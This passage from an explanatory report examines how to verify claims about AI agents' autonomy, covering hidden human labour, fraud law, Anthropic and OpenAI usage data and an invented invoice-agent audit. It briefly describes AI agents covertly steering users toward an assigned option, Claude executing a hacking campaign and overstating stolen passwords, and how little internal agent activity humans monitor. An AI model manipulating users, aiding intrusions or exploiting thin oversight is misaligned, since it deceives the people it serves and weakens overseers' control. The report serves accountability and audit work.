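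It is unclear how many visits needed a person. The system required about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which summarises The Information's reporting. That seems to conflict with Amazon's phrase "a small minority", but the first figure may count individual reviews and the second whole visits. If staff reviewed five doubtful moments in each difficult visit, 700 reviews would come from 140 visits, or 14 percent of the total. Some of the reviews may also have served only to produce training data, and the rate may have fallen in the two years before Amazon replied. Amazon could have resolved the uncertainty by publishing the number of receipts that a person changed or completed.

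Builder.ai, a London start-up that sold custom-made apps, was also the subject of a viral story that went beyond the evidence. It advertised an AI assistant called Natasha. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much of its coding was done by AI. When it became insolvent in May 2025, posts spread online saying that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be its AI. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, interviewed former employees and rejected that story. The company did employ many developers to build customers' apps, but they were not impersonating a chatbot. Its earlier claims about automated coding may still have been exaggerated. The size of its engineering staff doesn't show whether they were, because a software company would employ many engineers either way.

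### What fraud law can reach

An authority that wants to challenge an autonomy claim in the United States has several legal routes, and they protect different people.

| Route | Whom it protects | State of mind to prove | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(2) | Buyers of shares and other securities | Negligence | Presto |
| Exchange Act, section 10(b), and Rule 10b-5 | Buyers and sellers of securities | Knowledge or recklessness | The SEC's suit against Saniger |
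| Criminal securities fraud and wire fraud | Investors and, for wire fraud, others cheated of money or property | Intent, beyond reasonable doubt | The prosecution of Saniger |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Consumers | None | Misleading advertisements |

The securities routes also require the falsehood to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. To show this in the Presto case, the SEC cited the analyst who would have taken the human labour into account when rating the shares.

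None of these securities laws creates a general duty to reveal human roles. Under section 17(a)(2), leaving out a fact is unlawful only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court likewise held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. If Presto had written only that its product "uses speech recognition in drive-through ordering", with no rate and no claim about eliminating human work, the SEC would have had a much weaker case, even if the same workers had typed the same orders. Likewise, the robotaxi companies that declined to give Senator Markey their rates of remote help did not make a false statement by declining.

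The law can also favour vague claims over precise ones. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025), a federal court in California dismissed a suit over a company's AI claims because the claims were predictions or "puffery", meaning praise too general for anyone to rely on. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with concrete, verifiable metrics. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to call its product "powered by advanced AI" instead of giving a percentage, which would lower the risk of a lawsuit but leave the public with less to check.

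Securities cases also do little to help a product's users. Shoppers who tapped "buy" in Nate's app presumably expected software, not call-centre workers, to handle their billing details. But the charges against Saniger concern what he told investors, and any money the SEC recovers would not go to the shoppers.

Consumer law could in principle cover hidden human labour. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. The hard part is often showing that the human role matters to the buyer. Few people care who entered their restaurant order if it arrives correct, but many would care if a stranger could see their card number or look around their kitchen through a robot's cameras. This was easier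 to show in California's case against Tesla, because a driver who wrongly believes the car is watching the road can die in a crash.

Some FTC cases concern work that an automated product leaves to people, including its own customers. Alto Litigation's *AI Washing Revisited* describes one against the sellers of a business scheme, who suggested it could put buyers "on the road to replacing your full-time income". The FTC complained that the scheme took clients many hours and significant effort. Under an order agreed in May 2025, the sellers had to stop offering it and give up assets to fund refunds.

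Two criminal cases from 2026 come close to the claims companies now make about AI agents. In April, prosecutors in New York charged officers of a company that claimed to sell AI-driven business automation. As Quinn Emanuel describes the indictment, the alleged lies concern the company's finances, not how much its software did on its own. In August, a federal jury in California convicted Japheth Dillman, founder of the cryptocurrency start-up Block Bits, of fraud for falsely telling investors that the company's automatic trading platform was up and running, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. His co-founder testified against him after making a plea agreement.

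## What usage data and developers' accounts show about AI agents

Securities investigators needed access to internal records to find out who was entering Presto's orders. AI agents are AI models with tools that let them run code, send messages or take other actions, and most of the evidence about their autonomy comes from their developers. California once required companies to report how often people took over from self-driving test cars, but nobody collects compulsory counts like these for coding agents. Software agents do leave records of their steps, however, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published several studies based on those records.

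### Five roles for the user

The label "agent" is weak evidence of how autonomous a product is. Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that the term has no standard definition and that leading companies emphasize different features. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires the model to direct its own process and choose its own tools, so a system that needs permission for every step could still qualify.

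Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for advice |
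| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except where it needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone; the user can watch |

In the running example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user decides to look for reports and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and does the data analysis themselves. At Level 3, the agent does the reading and asks which topics to pursue. The user can pause it or request changes, but may have no way to take over.

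Every version of the example uses the same model, tools and computer. Feng and colleagues mainly argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. A high benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a product works alone.

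Users, as well as developers, can choose an agent's level of autonomy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn approvals off, so the same product can have some users who act as approvers and others who act as observers. Capability also matters more in practice than the argument suggests, because people who use an unreliable agent at Level 5 will soon end up correcting it.

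The levels have two gaps when used to check an autonomy claim. First, the "user" can be another AI, so an agent with a very involved user may have no human involved at all. Second, the levels cover only the user's role, not that of the developer's staff. Prosecutors allege that call-centre workers completed Nate's purchases by hand. If so, the shopper who tapped "buy" was still at most an approver or observer, and the app could have earned a high level even though people did all the work.

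Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which an independent body would issue to developers so that other developers and agents could learn how a given agent behaves. Before connecting its own agent to someone else's, a company could check how far the other agent would go without consulting anyone. Independent certification would improve on SAE International's levels for cars, which the manufacturer assigns. But a certificate for Claude Code would have to specify the approval setting. A model update could also make the certificate out of date, much as new driving software can do to the test miles behind a California permit.

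They suggest evaluating an agent together with a user who can help, instead of scoring only what it achieves alone. Such a test could measure how much help the agent needs, which is close to what an autonomy claim is about.

### One turn in a thousand

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains the most detailed public data on how people supervise agents. The data comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. In the API data, Anthropic can see individual tool calls, such as one file edit or one web search, but can't reliably link them into sessions. Claude classified the data from both sources because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

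Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in one turn. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

The claim that "Claude Code works on its own for 45 minutes" was true of about one turn in a thousand. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the user base doubled, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

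Run time is a weak measure of autonomy even for the long turns. A faster model does the same job in less time, and an agent that splits work among several subagents finishes sooner, so these improvements can make an agent look less autonomous. A slow or stuck agent looks more autonomous. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Run time also doesn't show whether the user was watching.

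How long an agent runs is different from how long its task would take a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours about half the time. That figure measures how hard the tasks are. Anthropic compares it with the 42 minutes that its longest turns lasted at the time and infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, though it concedes that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The inference is plausible, but METR's tests have no real-world consequences. A user whose company would lose data if the agent made a mistake may have good reason to stop it earlier.

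### More interruptions, fewer approvals

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. An intervention rate could therefore make either group's agent look more autonomous, depending on whether approvals count as interventions. Suppose a newcomer approves all 200 actions in a 20-turn session and interrupts once, while an experienced user runs an identical session with approvals off and interrupts twice. The experienced user intervened twice as often if only interruptions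 count, but about a hundredth as often if approvals count too.

Some of the difference may come from who becomes an experienced user. The approval data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that often may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. A count of human interruptions omits these stops, just as a count of remote takeovers omits a robotaxi's requests for advice. In 35 percent of the stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12 percent it asked for passwords or other access. A count of all questions would mix very different kinds of dependence, because a user who picks the approach shapes the result, while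 one who enters a password may only be giving permission.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The two changes together are better evidence of growing autonomy than run time is, whereas fewer interventions alone could mean that people had stopped checking. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and Anthropic's engineers presumably use Claude more effectively than most customers do.

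### What the provider can see

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls from its public API. It found that 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans appeared to be involved in 67 percent of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest.

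The 73 percent figure probably overstates the human involvement visible in the records. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript can contain a person's message because the agent is moderating it, not because that person is directing the agent. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound.

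They may understate human involvement in the customers' services. Suppose an insurer's agent drafts decisions on claims, and an employee approves each one in the insurer's own software. Anthropic would see the agent draft the decisions but not the employee approve them. It acknowledges that an agent that seems autonomous from its side may have human review downstream that it can't observe. Even an honest model provider is therefore badly placed to vouch for the autonomy of a product that another company has built on its model. Only the company that runs the product has records of both the agent's work and the human review.

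The figure is also a share of tool calls, not of agents. If one coding agent makes 900 calls under a programmer's supervision and 100 small agents make one unsupervised call each, 90 percent of the calls have a human in the loop, but only one agent in 101 does. Anthropic warns that its sample overrepresents work with many sequential calls, such as software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the calls. Some of the calls may have been tests or simulations. Anthropic couldn't tell, for instance, whether the financial trades Claude ordered were executed.

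### Sixty hours in a day

Later usage data describes larger jobs. In OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (June 2026), 25.6 percent of sampled individual users of its Codex agent had made at least one request that a language model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The share counts these users whether or not Codex finished the job, and OpenAI treats the time thresholds as "directional rather than exact". The figure is good evidence of what people now ask agents to do, but not of how much help the agents needed.

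According to OpenAI's internal figures, by June 2026 the heaviest 1 percent of daily users at the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by running several agents in parallel. To watch all of it, someone awake for 16 hours and doing nothing else would have had to follow almost four agents at a time. So these users can't have followed all the work closely as it happened, just as 70 remote assistants can't continuously watch 3,000 Waymos. They could still have checked every result afterwards, or had other agents do so.

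Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Like most of the February findings about Claude Code, this analysis covers interactive sessions, in which a person converses with the agent. Programmers can also have a script start Claude Code on a schedule, with nobody at the keyboard, so data on interactive sessions probably misses many of the runs with the least human involvement.

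### Anthropic's 26 percent

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. Both companies expect AI eventually to design its own successors without human help, which they call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating more of its research to AI, but says of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet".

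Anthropic used a scale from Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published by the research group Epoch AI. The scale has six automation levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, "AI collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "AI leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results.

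According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company wants the public to be able to track how much research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where computing power goes. In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

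A reader could accurately summarise this data as "AI takes part in over 90 percent of the research", "AI leads 26 percent" or "AI does none of it alone". The word "leads" is the most likely to be misunderstood, because in ordinary speech a project's leader decides its purpose and when it is finished, but on Epoch AI's scale people still make the request and approve the outcome when AI leads.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, then sorted them into a hierarchy whose finest level has 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

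Anthropic therefore used its own product to measure that product's contribution. The result could still be right, and people would struggle to classify 15,000 tasks consistently. But Anthropic's February study had found that Claude tends to report human involvement where there is none, which would make the index too low. A model reading documents that mostly record finished work might also miss the conversations in which people decided what to do, which would make the index too high. The rise from under 1 percent is too large for such errors to explain easily, provided Anthropic used the same method both times, but the exact level in August is less certain.

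### OpenAI's workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses different measures, including the agent-workday, which is eight hours of agent running time. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By November the ratio was 5.7, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

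Agents put in three-quarters of the hours spent on OpenAI's research in August, but this doesn't show that they did three-quarters of the research. An agent may spend eight hours on a dead end, or on an experiment that a researcher would have dismissed in five minutes. The hours are more useful for estimating how much supervision was possible. If researchers had spent their whole workday watching agents one at a time, they could have watched about 32 percent of the agents' running time in August and 18 percent in November.

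OpenAI also found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks. If agents attempted 100 such tasks and succeeded at 60, 33 of them with help, they would complete 27 of the 100 alone, but a company could say that 45 percent of successful tasks needed no human intervention.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a newer figure that also counts failures: OpenAI's agents now finish 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. Because the tasks are shorter and the denominator is different, comparing the two figures can't show whether agents improved. The 46 percent is also an average, and results varied widely by kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding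 tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026), the November document behind these newer figures, also covers lines of code, numbers of experiments and researchers' opinions. None of OpenAI's numbers can be converted into Anthropic's 26 percent. One lab could use ten agent-workdays per human workday while people closely direct every task, and another could let AI lead most tasks with far fewer agent hours.

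### The case for one standard

Companies now voluntarily and sporadically disclose how much of their research they have handed to AI, and they report it in their own units. Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments should therefore set a reporting standard. They want a US government centre for AI standards to write common measures quickly, and outside assessors to examine what companies report.

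They also argue that a single percentage can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If AI leads two or three tasks in every line, people still lead most of the work in each one. If it leads all the tasks in two lines and six tasks elsewhere, those two lines could run almost without human direction. The company's figure would be 26 percent in both cases. The report therefore recommends giving an automation level for each category of task, and a warning wherever AI leads every task in a line of research.

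It states that people review less than 0.01 percent of internal agent activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, and people look at about 50 of those, or roughly one in every one to two million transcripts overall. The figure counts only reviews by safety staff looking for harmful behaviour. It excludes a researcher who reads an agent's code before using it, although an autonomy claim might leave out that kind of person. The figure therefore shows that automated systems do nearly all the safety monitoring, but it doesn't show how much of the agents' work people read.

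Even when a human approves an AI agent's work, the approval may mean little. The report cites a trial in which AI agents were covertly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86 percent of the time. Some of those people would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than the figure suggests. The result is still a reason to doubt that the human who "makes the final decision" is really the one deciding. The report suggests testing human approvers by planting flawed proposals among real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones they reject.

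Apollo Research has an interest in this debate because it warns about loss of control over AI and tests monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI. But its argument for common units doesn't depend on those warnings, and the companies partly agree with it. OpenAI wrote in September that it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency recommended making reports similar to Anthropic's automation levels mandatory in a report dated 16 November 2026. The recommendation would need legislation to take effect.

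A standard alone wouldn't make the numbers checkable. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests what the public might get from such access. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions. An assessment like this is weaker than published evidence but considerably better than a company's word, because someone outside the company saw the material and could say what was missing.

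### Who ran the espionage campaign?

Companies also make claims about what AI did in a single achievement or incident. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, with people needed at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each operation.

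The estimate depends heavily on what is counted. Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. If every action counted equally, five human decisions among thousands would put the AI's share above 99 percent, so Anthropic must have been estimating something else, such as the share of the labour. The human share was much larger if actions are weighted by importance, because people chose the targets, built the system that divided the attack into innocent-looking tasks, and approved steps such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

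Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but not what they did on their own computers. Its study of API customers had the same limitation, but the attackers were spies and so had more reason to hide their work. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so someone had to check its results, and much of that checking may have happened where Anthropic couldn't see it.

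Several security researchers doubted the account at the time, objecting that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let others confirm the attack. They also found it odd that hackers could get so much more out of the model than researchers could. Those objections justify caution about the percentage, but they are weaker against the basic claim that an AI carried out many steps of a real attack, because Anthropic had the logs and was admitting that criminals had misused its product.

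### An enzyme and 950 agents

A dispute from September 2026 concerns Anthropic's announcement that around 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was essentially what his former team had already found and shared with Claude in unpublished form. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the announcement implied.

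Anthropic told the New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists can't read them. If that's true, it answers the suspicion that the idea leaked from Copenhagen, but not the question of how much Anthropic's own scientists guided the agents. Someone had to choose the databases, decide what would count as an interesting enzyme, and pick this candidate over others. The discovery was largely autonomous if Claude did all of that, but if people did it and the agents carried out the search, Claude's role was closer to that of a very fast research assistant.

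The number of agents shows the scale of the search but not who directed it. At most, 950 agents working for 21 hours did about 20,000 hours of searching. The original instructions and a list of the points at which people narrowed the search would be far better evidence of who directed it.

### Who contributed what to a proof

The difficulty of judging an AI system's autonomy is especially clear in mathematics, where a computer can check that a proof is correct without showing who thought of it. In 2026, OpenAI produced a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Pistillo and colleagues report that the company ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. The verification confirms that the solution is correct, but neither it nor the number of agents shows what the people involved contributed.

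*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Google DeepMind's paper on its mathematics agent Aletheia, proposes standard levels for rating how autonomous and how novel an AI-assisted result is. It also proposes "human-AI interaction cards" that document the exchanges between people and the system. Other mathematicians could use these cards to judge whether a prompt merely posed the problem or supplied the key idea.

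A card would also need to cover what people did after the AI answered. In a related project, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Human experts graded 200 candidate answers and found that 137 were fundamentally flawed and only 13 correctly solved the problem as Erdős had meant it. Aletheia may have found a given solution without any hints, but experts had to separate it from many more failures. People do similar sorting whenever they select an "autonomous" discovery from many attempts, and a record of the prompts alone would not show it.

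Disclosure of AI use is already common in mathematics, but it is not uniform. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that about half of new papers disclosed some AI contribution. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for humans. Author lists reflect these policies, so they are poor evidence of who did the work. They may omit a human who guided Claude or an AI that did most of the proving.

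### What developers leave out

These studies and disputes involve a few companies that publish an unusual amount. The AI Agent Index, a survey by academic researchers, covers the wider market. Its 2025 edition, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents using public documents and information from developers. It found that browser agents tended to work at Levels 4 and 5 of the scale described above, with few chances for the user to step in during a task.

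Developers published much more about what their agents can do than about how they had tested them. Of 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than its underlying model. The Index found no internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Some of those developers may have run tests and kept the results private, so the Index measures what developers disclosed rather than how much they tested. It describes the market at the end of 2025, before most of the usage data from Anthropic and OpenAI appeared.

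## How to audit an autonomy claim about an AI agent

An auditor with access to a company's records can pick ordinary tasks and find out who worked on each one, rather than inferring the human role from run times or posting schedules. The procedure has seven steps, each of which deals with a problem that came up in an earlier case.

| Step | Earlier case that supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Rewrite the claim as task, conditions, human roles and rate | Waymo named one human role but gave no rate |
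| 2. List everyone who can touch the work | Presto's rates left out its workers abroad |
| 3. Fix the unit of work and the meaning of "intervention" before seeing data | California let test companies judge which takeovers counted |
| 4. Trace a random sample of tasks through logs | Federal crash reports omit remote help that didn't end in a crash |
| 5. Compare the result with staffing and payroll | Waymo's 70 assistants put an upper limit on its remote help |
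| 6. Withdraw human help in a safe setting | Waymos stood still when a blackout in San Francisco slowed human replies |
| 7. Publish the rate with its definition, and repeat after major changes | Tesla switched from "unsupervised" to "autonomous" miles without explaining the difference |

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A vendor sells an AI agent that processes supplier invoices for other companies. The agent handles 10,000 invoices a day, and the vendor advertises that "95% of tasks need no human".

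### Rewriting the claim and listing the people

The advertisement gives a rate but leaves out the task, the conditions and the human roles. The auditor and the vendor might agree on this version: "In March, the agent processed 95 percent of typed invoices under $10,000, from arrival to a final entry in the customer's accounts. Nobody at the vendor, its contractors or the customer read, changed or approved those entries."

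Whether an agent completes a task autonomously depends on where the task ends. An agent that drafts a bookkeeping entry for a clerk to approve has finished the drafting but not the bookkeeping. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks chemistry agents by the outermost loop of work they can close without mandatory human help. An agent that designs and simulates molecules but needs a chemist to run every experiment closes only the computational loop.

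*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering where it operates. It proposes that auditors borrow a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which specifies the conditions a system is designed to operate in.

The claim also has to name its evidence. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. Zhao also allows a verdict of "undecidable", but the auditor must then name the missing record.

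The list of people should include the vendor's staff, its contractors and their subcontractors, and the customer's employees. It should separate those who do the work from those who advise or only watch. BSI similarly distinguishes remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving in a standard for low-speed automated vehicles.

Some of the people who help an agent may work for neither the vendor nor the customer. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got into the car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). In the invoice example, a supplier who retypes an invoice after receiving an automatic query has done some of the agent's work.

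### Deciding what to count

Suppose a web agent and its user take 100 actions on one task. The user takes over twice and performs 20 of the actions.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Takeovers divided by all actions | 2% |
| Human actions divided by all actions | 20% |
| Human actions divided by agent actions | 25% |
| Share of tasks with any human involvement | 100% |

Researchers use several of these measures. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) calls the 2 percent figure intervention frequency and the 25 percent figure intervention intensity. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, uses the 20 percent figure as its human intervention rate. The share of tasks with any human involvement is the best measure for checking a claim that tasks "need no human".

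The borderline cases need rules too. For the invoice agent, the auditor might decide that:

- a clerk's approval counts as an intervention;
- a contractor who reads an invoice and changes nothing counts, because a person checked it;
- a correction within 30 days counts, because the agent's work needed repair;
- labelling old invoices to train the agent doesn't count, but the people who do it stay on the list.

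Another auditor might reasonably choose different rules, but it is important to write them down before seeing the data, so that nobody can adjust them to get a better rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends this kind of pre-registration.

### Tracing tasks through logs

The auditor draws a random sample from a complete list of the month's tasks, including those the agent failed or abandoned. The list should come from the customers' records of invoices received, which the vendor can't edit to remove awkward cases. Drawing the sample after the month ends prevents staff from giving the chosen tasks special treatment, as Nate allegedly did with orders from potential investors.

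For each task, the auditor then looks for every person who was involved in it, starting with the agent's log if there is one. Staufer and colleagues found that only 10 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index gave users detailed records of the agents' actions. For many business agents, they couldn't tell from public documents whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

Vendors may describe their logs as tamper-proof. In a common design, each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so an entry that is edited later no longer matches the hash in the next one. This makes tampering evident, but it doesn't show that the log was complete or true when it was written.

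In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs an agent omit the AI model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The hash chain was still valid in all 28 runs. Omissions also happen without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the software that ran the agent wrote the log. When they compared the log with a second record kept outside that software, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

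A record of messages between the agent's software and the AI model wouldn't show that a contractor had typed an entry directly into a customer's accounts. An autonomy audit therefore also needs records from the system where the work ends up, showing which user account made each entry.

Even those records can mislead if contractors log in with the agent's account. Zhao describes a similar problem in a hypothetical case, where a company's email agent has a signed log of three emails but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The auditor can't tell whether the agent or a person sent the extra one. A vendor that wants its claim to be checkable should give every worker a separate login.

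Some tasks will remain untraceable, and the auditor should report how much they could change the result. If 100 of 400 tasks clearly involved no human, 260 clearly involved one and 40 lacked records, the share without human involvement was between 25 and 35 percent, before allowing for sampling error.

### What the invented audit finds

The auditor samples 400 invoices and traces all of them. The customers' staff were not involved in 380, or 95 percent, which is evidently the source of the advertisement's figure. But the vendor's contractors handled 280 of those 380. That leaves 100 of the 400, or 25 percent, that no human handled.

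Like Presto, the vendor got its high rate by leaving out off-site workers.

A different random sample would give a slightly different result. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found in the sample and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.25 and n = 400, the margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 21 and 29 percent. A sample of 100 would have doubled the margin but still been precise enough to reject the 95 percent claim.

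The auditor then checks the payroll, which lists 50 contractors on eight-hour shifts. At four minutes an invoice, each can handle 120 a day, or 6,000 of the 10,000 daily invoices between them. Staffing alone therefore can't support the 95 percent claim. If only 5 percent of invoices needed a person, four or five contractors could do the work, and the vendor would have to explain why it pays 50.

The payroll also appears to conflict with the sample. If contractors handle at least 280 of every 400 invoices, they handle about 7,000 a day, which is more than the 6,000 they could manage at four minutes each. Sampling error is unlikely to explain that gap. The contractors may need only three and a half minutes per invoice, or the vendor may use a second contracting firm it didn't list. The auditor has to find out which before publishing, since a missing firm might also have worked on some of the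 100 invoices that seemed to involve no human.

### When the sample contains no interventions

If an agent completes 300 sampled tasks without intervention, its true intervention rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At a 1 percent rate, each task would have a 99 percent chance of needing no intervention, so the chance of 300 such tasks in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent.

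The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three. After n independent tasks with no interventions, the upper limit on the intervention rate is about 3 divided by n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

An agent that does 10,000 tasks a day with an intervention rate of 1 percent would need 100 interventions daily. A vendor that advertises less than one intervention per thousand tasks would need a sample of about 3,000 tasks with no interventions to support its claim.

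The rule works only if the tasks are independent. Three hundred nearly identical invoices from one supplier are closer to one test than to 300. So are 300 tasks from a quiet week, because people may have to step in often when a tax rule changes or a website the agent uses is redesigned.

### Withdrawing the people

The vendor could object that contractors opened many invoices the agent would have processed correctly without help. Logs record that a person was involved but not whether the agent needed it. To find out, the auditor has to run the agent without the contractors and measure what it completes.

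The San Francisco outage did this to Waymo by accident. An auditor can do it safely by running a copy of the system on real past invoices, with no ability to make payments. Suppose the agent is given 400 invoices and enters 240 correctly, stops and asks for help with 120, and enters 40 wrongly.

The agent completed 60 percent of the invoices correctly by itself, although only 25 percent had gone through without a human in normal operation. The contractors had therefore been handling many invoices that the agent could have done alone. The vendor deserves credit for the higher figure, but it is still far below 95 percent.

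The 40 wrong entries matter more than the 120 where the agent stopped. The vendor knows which invoices need a person when the agent stops, but someone may have to check all 280 completed entries to find the 40 errors it didn't flag. The number of tasks that need a human therefore depends on how many errors the customer will accept, so the auditor should report the error rate next to the completion rate.

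The auditor can then bring the people back to see how much they add. *HAS-Bench* measures this with the rescue rate, the share of the tasks the agent failed alone that it completes once a human takes part. If staff help it complete 120 of the 160 invoices it failed, the rescue rate is 75 percent. The auditor could also withdraw the contractors and the customers' clerks separately to see which group the agent depends on.

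A short test can't measure human help whose effects take longer to appear. If the vendor's staff rewrite the agent's instructions every month as suppliers change their invoice formats, the agent could pass a one-day test without the staff's help and still get steadily worse over the following months.

### Publishing the result

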